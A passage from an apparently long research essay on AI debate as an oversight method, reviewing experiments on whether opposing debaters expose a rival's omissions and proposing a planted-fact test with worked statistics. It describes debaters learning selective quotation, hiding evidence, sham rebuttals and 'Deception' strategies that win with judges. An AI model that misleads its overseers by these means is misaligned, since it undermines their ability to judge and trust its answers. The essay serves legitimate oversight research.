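Replies can't account for all of the remaining two points either, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. Arnesen and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training new models for a single turn. One-turn debate and one-turn double consultancy have the same format, since neither side sees the other's speech. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and all of these differences were significant except those with the final consultant.

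Training against an opponent can therefore make speeches more useful even if the two sides never answer each other. Unlike a consultant, a debater is judged against an opponent. If it repeats itself while the opponent quotes good evidence, it looks weak, so repetition stops earning reward.

Adding a second turn to one-turn debates also made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy, even though it gave the debaters their only chance to reply and space for more quotations. Useful replies and distracting repetition may have cancelled each other out, but nothing in the results suggests that they did. The only hint that replies mattered is on the harder questions, where debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones, and even this could be an effect of the different training.

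Two independent cases can expose many omissions because these questions have only two answers. A passage that counts against one answer usually supports the other, so the debater defending that other answer will quote it anyway, as happened with the barred door. That debater doesn't need to notice that the opponent left anything out, which models have difficulty doing.

Some facts matter only because of what the other side has said. In the holiday debate, Bob would have no reason to mention an expedited passport service when arguing for Bali until Alice said that the passport wouldn't arrive in time. Her half-truth would go uncorrected if each debater made a case without replying to the other. The 77% accuracy offers little reassurance to a developer who mainly fears omissions of this kind, because replies seem to have contributed almost nothing to it.

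### Why the replies made so little difference

Arnesen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar results of debate and double consultancy. The debaters may not have meaningfully rebutted each other, or the judge may have gained nothing from the rebuttals it read.

The published transcripts support the first explanation. In the debate about the man and his girlfriend, one debater claimed in its opening speech that its opponent's quotations were not in the story, although the opponent had not yet spoken. In its second speech, it made the same charge against a genuine quotation and then quoted that sentence itself. Another debate was about how many times a Mrs Perkins meets an actress called Darling. The debater arguing for two meetings complained in its opening speech that the opponent had not addressed the second one, again before the opponent had spoken. Its second speech contained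 no quotations and repeated the same few sentences.

These debaters had learned phrases that sound like rebuttals and used them whether or not there was anything to rebut. Two randomly chosen questions can't show how common this was, but other studies found similar weaknesses. Michael and colleagues' judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 1.6, and the human debaters averaged only 2.5. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to respond adequately.

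The judge may also have been part of the problem. It was instructed to reply with only a debater's name and a percentage, so it couldn't work through whether a second speech had really answered an opening. This can't be the whole explanation, because a rebuttal helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which also couldn't reason before answering. But Parrish and colleagues found that even good rebuttals written by people did not make human judges more accurate, although those judges could read the story.

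It is also possible that the debaters and the judge were both capable enough to leave little to rebut. If the honest side's opening already contains the decisive passage, a second speech can only repeat it. This is plausible for many QuALITY questions, because they have definite answers that a careful reader can find in the text.

Replacing the models' second speeches with good rebuttals written by people would help separate these explanations. If the judge became more accurate, the debaters had been the problem, and better training might fix it. If nothing changed, the developer would need a different judge or questions where rebuttals make a difference.

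The answer matters because supporters of debate rely on opponents' replies to deal with manipulation. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about these experiments, Michael (2024) was asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to lie or manipulate. He answered that "what we have to rely on is the other debater pointing out those issues", and added that current models were not very good at either judging or debating.

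### Omissions in the last speech

In Arnesen and colleagues' format, even a perfect opponent could not have exposed every omission. The judge reads two speeches from each debater, and the debaters write their second speeches at the same time. Each can use its second speech to point out what the other left out of its opening, but the debate ends before either can respond to omissions in the other's second speech.

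In the debate about Mrs Perkins, for example, the debater arguing for two meetings quoted a scene in which Darling and a man called Carlton sit down "across from her, not recognizing her at first". In its final speech, the other debater quoted the scene again and claimed that it was a meeting between Darling and Carlton, without saying who "her" was. The first debater could have corrected this in one sentence, but had no turn left.

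Training reinforces the problem. An opening speech is scored on the judge's opinion after the opponent has replied, so leaving out an obvious passage may lose reward. A second speech is scored without a reply, so if a selective quotation sways the judge, the model learns to quote selectively again.

With a fixed third turn, the final speeches would still go unanswered. Michael and colleagues instead let the judge decide after each round whether to continue, so debaters had to argue as though the opponent might get another chance to reply. They recommend keeping this feature when training models, but it requires a patient judge. In 25% of the debates judged wrongly, the judge had stopped after one round. In 8%, the judge had changed sides and stopped immediately, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

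### Old models and later experiments

Llama 3 8B and GPT-4-Turbo are far behind the models of late 2026. A stronger debater may notice what its opponent has left out and point it out clearly, and a judge that reasons before answering may make better use of that information. But stronger debaters may also become better at hiding evidence, and Arnesen and colleagues warn that more capable models might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments. The study also tested only reading comprehension, where the debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text.

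Their experiment nevertheless remains the main evidence on self-play with hidden texts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) still cited it for self-play when reviewing the field in October 2026. The newer training studies listed in that review used mathematics, where the judge can read the whole problem. Newer models do not automatically make rebuttals useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found no measurable benefit from them, though its judges could also see the whole problem.

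*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up. It also used hidden texts from QuALITY, with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, but improved the models' instructions and left their weights unchanged. In each generation, a tournament eliminated the weaker half of 35 sets of instructions, and a model wrote variations on the rest.

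Instructions that won more debates also tended to produce more accurate verdicts. In one run with the smallest model and ten questions, the correlation was 0.89. That figure includes a control group of deliberately inept strategies, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. In another run, strategies in a category called "Deception" were the most successful at the end, having overtaken appeals to rationality in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues didn't compare debates with and without replies, so their results support the link between winning and accuracy but don't explain it.

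Carro and colleagues tested much stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technological developments. There was no hidden text, and the debaters had no training in debate. Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one version, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The human result suggests that hearing a second side can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but without a double consultancy for comparison, it is unclear whether the debaters' replies to each other contributed.

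## Testing a debate set-up with a planted fact

Most debate experiments measure how often the judge picks the correct answer. To measure how often opponents expose omissions, an experimenter also has to know what a debater left out, and the surest way to know is to plant the fact beforehand.

### Why verdict accuracy doesn't measure exposure

Suppose a developer runs 100 debates under each of two set-ups. In every debate, Alice defends a wrong answer and leaves out a fact that would defeat it.

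| Outcome | Set-up 1 | Set-up 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob states the fact, and the judge rejects Alice's answer | 65 | 15 |
| Bob states the fact, and the judge accepts her answer | 5 | 5 |
| Bob never states it, and the judge rejects her answer | 10 | 60 |
| Bob never states it, and the judge accepts her answer | 20 | 20 |

The judge is right 75 times under both set-ups, but Bob exposes the omission 70 times under the first and 20 under the second. Under the second, the judge may have other good evidence or may just distrust Alice, and that distrust will lead to mistakes when she is right. Bob exposed the omission in the five debates in the second row, but verdict accuracy counts these debates the same as those in which he said nothing.

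### Law students who bought their facts

Researchers studied a similar question in human advocates long before AI debate. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested the claim that opposing lawyers bring out all the relevant facts. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a case about a man who stabbed a friend during a fight and pleaded self-defence. The experiment had four steps:

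1. Each student received a role. Partisan students earned more if their client won, while neutral students had to help the judge reach a fair decision.
2. Each student learned whether the opposing attorney was partisan or neutral.
3. The students had five chances to buy facts about the case, and each additional fact cost more than the last. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of these facts favoured the student's side.
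4. The students chose which facts to send to the judge.

Partisan students passed on almost no facts that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues measured slant on an index where 0 means a student passed on the same mix of facts they had found, and values near 1 mean they passed on almost only favourable ones. Partisan groups averaged 0.81 to 0.97, and neutral groups 0.01 to 0.15.

The researchers then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both sides.

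| Pair | Split of facts found | Split of facts presented | Distinct facts presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50–50 | about 50–50 | 19.8 |
| Two partisan | 50–50 | about 50–50 | 18.8 |
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 | 19.9 |
| Two partisan | 25–75 | 36–64 | 18.1 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 | 20.3 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | 33–67 | 20.3 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 | 19.3 |

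In the mixed pairs, the first number in each split is the share that favoured the partisan student's client. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, so they do not show that opposed advocates gave the judge more facts than neutral ones did.

Two partisans gave the judge an accurate picture when the evidence was balanced, but made the weaker side look stronger when it wasn't. Students on the weaker side bought 27.5 facts on average, and their opponents bought 17. With a quarter of the facts favouring the weaker side, it would have found about 7 favourable facts and its opponents about 13. If each side had sent only those, the weaker side would have supplied about 35% of the total, close to the 36% in the table.

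The same averages imply that the weaker side knew roughly nine or more facts damaging to its own client that never reached the judge. About 21 of its 27.5 facts hurt its client, but the judge received only about 18 facts from both students together, of which about 12 favoured the stronger side. The stronger side could have stated few of the missing facts, because it had stopped buying facts much earlier.

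These omissions may not have mattered much, since the stronger side was already ahead. The students also worked in separate cubicles and never saw what the other side presented, so the experiment resembles double consultancy more than debate. Lind and colleagues reported no verdicts, so their results show what the advocates found and stated, not what a judge would have believed.

In their study, partisan students bought significantly more facts than neutral ones only when the evidence was against them. A debater that needs a planted fact to win is in the same position, so the test may overstate how hard it would search when comfortably ahead.

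### When only one side knows the damaging fact

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker and colleagues came closer to planting a single fact by giving the party who deserved to lose some information that would discredit its case. In the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled the evidence and a referee only listened and decided. In the inquisitorial procedure, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties answered as witnesses with a stake in the result.

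When the other party knew nothing about the discrediting information, the inquisitorial procedure was better both at revealing the hidden facts and at reaching accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure was better at both when that party had a clue about what the information was. An AI debater that can't see its opponent's files is in the first situation. A developer could give it a clue, or let the judge question the debater that has the files.

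In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when the decisive facts never came out, decision makers were more inclined to divide the amount at stake equally under the adversarial procedure than under the inquisitorial one. An AI judge might similarly end up giving each side a probability close to 50%. If it then has to name a winner, it will be right about half the time by luck, so experimenters should record that probability as well as the verdict.

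### The nearest AI experiments

A search found no AI debate studies from 2025 or 2026 that plant a fact and record whether the opponent exposes it. In hidden-text debates, both debaters have access to the facts hidden from the judge.

The most similar studies test AI systems that cooperate. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks that use a design from social psychology called a hidden profile. Each group member receives some shared information and a private clue, and the group can identify the right decision only by combining the clues.

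*Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of hidden-profile tasks, in which some information is given to only one member of a group. Groups discussed shared information much more than information only one member had, and they were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Nobody in these tasks needs a motive to conceal anything, so a fact can go unstated even without a strategic omission.

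*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compares AI agents' public statements with their private answers. Five agents answer a question independently and then discuss it for three rounds. In each round, every agent makes a public statement and also answers a private question. In one set of 120 tasks, the researchers also varied the number of informed agents from none to three. A planted-fact test can use both the private questions and the varying number of informed agents.

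### How to plant a fact

Take the earlier debate about whether a program is ready for release. Alice says it is, and the planted fact is that 3 of its 40 tests failed. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Write a case file in which one fact decides the question.** An invented program is best, because neither debater can know the answer from training. The file should also contain plenty of unimportant facts, or Bob will find the planted one too easily.
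2. **Check that the fact changes the verdict.** Show the judge Alice's case without the failed tests. Then show a fresh copy of the judge the same case with the failed tests and Alice's best reply to them. Keep the case only if the judge's belief in Alice falls far enough, for example from above 70% to below 30%.
3. **Let Alice profit from silence.** Assign her the answer that the fact damages, and reward her for winning. To study strategic omissions, let her decide whether to mention the fact, and set aside the debates in which she does. To test only Bob, write her opening statement for her so that the omission is the same every time.
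4. **Give Bob the case file** and run the debate under the rules that the developer plans to use.
5. **Record whether Bob notices the omission, states the fact and is believed.**

Step 2 includes Alice's reply in case she can explain the fact away. If, for example, she can say the three tests were for a feature the team has since removed, the case doesn't test what the developer wants to know.

### Recording the three steps

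To find out whether Bob has noticed the omission, the experimenter can copy the debate after each of Alice's statements and ask the copy of Bob what she has left out. The real Bob must not see this question, because it would prompt him to look for an omission. The question may prompt the copy too, so Bob's private reasoning is better evidence when it is available. If Bob states the fact in the debate, he counts as having noticed it, even if the other records don't show that he did.

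The experimenter should write down a strict definition of what counts as Bob stating the fact before reading any transcripts. For example, "Three of the 40 tests failed" counts, but "Alice's testing was incomplete" doesn't.

The hardest part to measure is whether the judge believes Bob. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after a three-round debate, and explained their final verdict in writing. Comparing their answers from before and after shows the effect of the whole debate. To isolate the effect of one fact, the experimenter also needs to ask the judge for a verdict and confidence just before Bob states it and again just after.

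Whether the exposure was credited depends on the judge's final belief. Suppose the judge's belief in Alice was 20% in step 2, when it saw the failed tests and her best reply. In the debate, its belief falls from 75% to 30% when Bob mentions the failures, then returns to 70% after Alice falsely says that the team fixed them. Bob exposed the omission, but the judge didn't credit the exposure. A reasonable rule would count an exposure as credited only if the final belief is below the 30% threshold from step 2.

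### Controls and variations

The most important control is a set of debates in which Alice omits nothing significant. The case file is the same except that all 40 tests passed. The experimenter counts how often Bob still alleges hidden failures and how often the judge believes him. Without this control, a critic that always alleges an omission would appear to be excellent at detecting them.

Economic theory gives another reason to include it. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to show a court. Without suitable safeguards, the court makes worse decisions when one party can also question the other to persuade the court that the other withheld evidence.

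Two further controls, ordinary consultancy and double consultancy, help to identify what Bob contributes. Ordinary consultancy shows how often the judge would find the failed tests without him. If Bob states the fact more often in the full debate than in double consultancy, the increase probably comes from his replies.

The experimenter can then vary the conditions:

- **Who knows the fact.** Bob may have the whole test log, only a hint (such as that Alice reran some tests the night before) or nothing. If he names the failures when he has nothing, he is guessing or the case file has leaked.
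- **The turn budget and the word limit.** If a longer limit makes Bob state the fact more often, he knew it but lacked space.
- **The speaking order.** *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that debates in which the sides take turns favour the second speaker. Swapping the order also shows whether Alice can save her omission for a statement that nobody will answer.
- **Which answer the fact damages.** The same study found models more persuasive when they defend what they already believe. The planted fact should therefore damage the answer the model prefers in half of the cases and the other answer in the rest.

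It is best to change one condition at a time. Carro and colleagues used the same debater in all their experiments, so that any difference in the gap between judge and debaters came from the judge. With three levels of knowledge and two settings each for turns, words and order, testing a baseline and each change separately requires six of the 24 possible combinations.

### A worked example

Suppose the baseline test gives these invented results:

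- Bob notices the omission in 80% of debates.
- When he notices it, he states the fact 70% of the time.
- When he states it, the judge believes him 60% of the time.

Each rate is conditional on the step before, so the rate of credited exposure is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336,

or about 34%. Each rate looks respectable, but two out of three omissions still succeed.

The number of debates needed to estimate a rate *r* to within a margin *m* at 95% confidence is roughly

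*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *m*².

With *r* = 0.336 and *m* = 0.05, this gives 343 debates per condition. Excluding controls, the six conditions above would need 2,058 debates, and all 24 combinations would need 8,232.

The formula assumes that the debates are independent, but debates about the same case file tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the developer writes 49 case files and runs seven debates on each. If the correlation between debates on the same file is 0.2, the 343 debates are worth only

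343 / (1 + 6 × 0.2) ≈ 156

independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 points to about 7.4. Writing more case files is therefore better than repeating the same ones.

The control debates help the developer interpret the 34%. Suppose Bob falsely alleges hidden failures in 15% of them and the judge believes 40% of these allegations. The judge then believes a false accusation in 6% of control debates. If Alice hides a decisive fact in one in five real debates, Bob will convince the judge of a true omission in 0.2 × 0.336 = 6.7% of these debates and of a false one in 0.8 × 0.06 = 4.8%. When Bob convinces the judge that Alice hid something, he will therefore be right only 58% of the time.

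### Which part to change

The three rates show where the 343 debates were lost.

| What happened | Debates | Credited exposure if this never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bob didn't notice the omission | 69 | 42% |
| Bob noticed but didn't state the fact | 82 | 48% |
| Bob stated it but the judge didn't believe him | 77 | 56% |
| Credited exposure | 115 | – |

More debates failed because Bob didn't state the fact than for any other reason, but the developer would gain most by making the judge believe him. If Bob stated the fact in the 82 debates where he kept it to himself, the judge would still believe him only 60% of the time, which would add about 49 credited exposures. If the judge believed every true disclosure, all 77 would count. (This assumes that the later rates stay the same. They might not, because a fact that is hard to notice may also be hard to explain.)

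If Bob rarely notices the omission, the developer should first check whether he opened the test log. If he didn't, he needs access or a hint. If he read the log and still missed the omission, he could list the important facts before reading Alice's case.

A low stating rate can have several causes, and the variations help to separate them. Suppose that doubling the word limit raises the rate from 70% to 85%, while the other two rates stay the same. Credited exposure then rises from 34% to 41%, which is about the smallest difference that two sets of 343 debates can distinguish from chance. The effect is much clearer in the stating rate, which rises by 15 points, more than twice its margin of error of about 7. If neither more words nor more turns help, the developer should look at what Bob said instead of stating the fact. He may have found an argument that moves the judge more than the failed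 tests do, in which case the problem is his incentives.

If the judge often rejects Bob's claims, the developer can show it the relevant part of the test log, and should then run the control debates again. If the judge now accepts more of Bob's true disclosures and fewer of his false accusations, it is using the log to check them. If it accepts more of both, it has only become easier to persuade.
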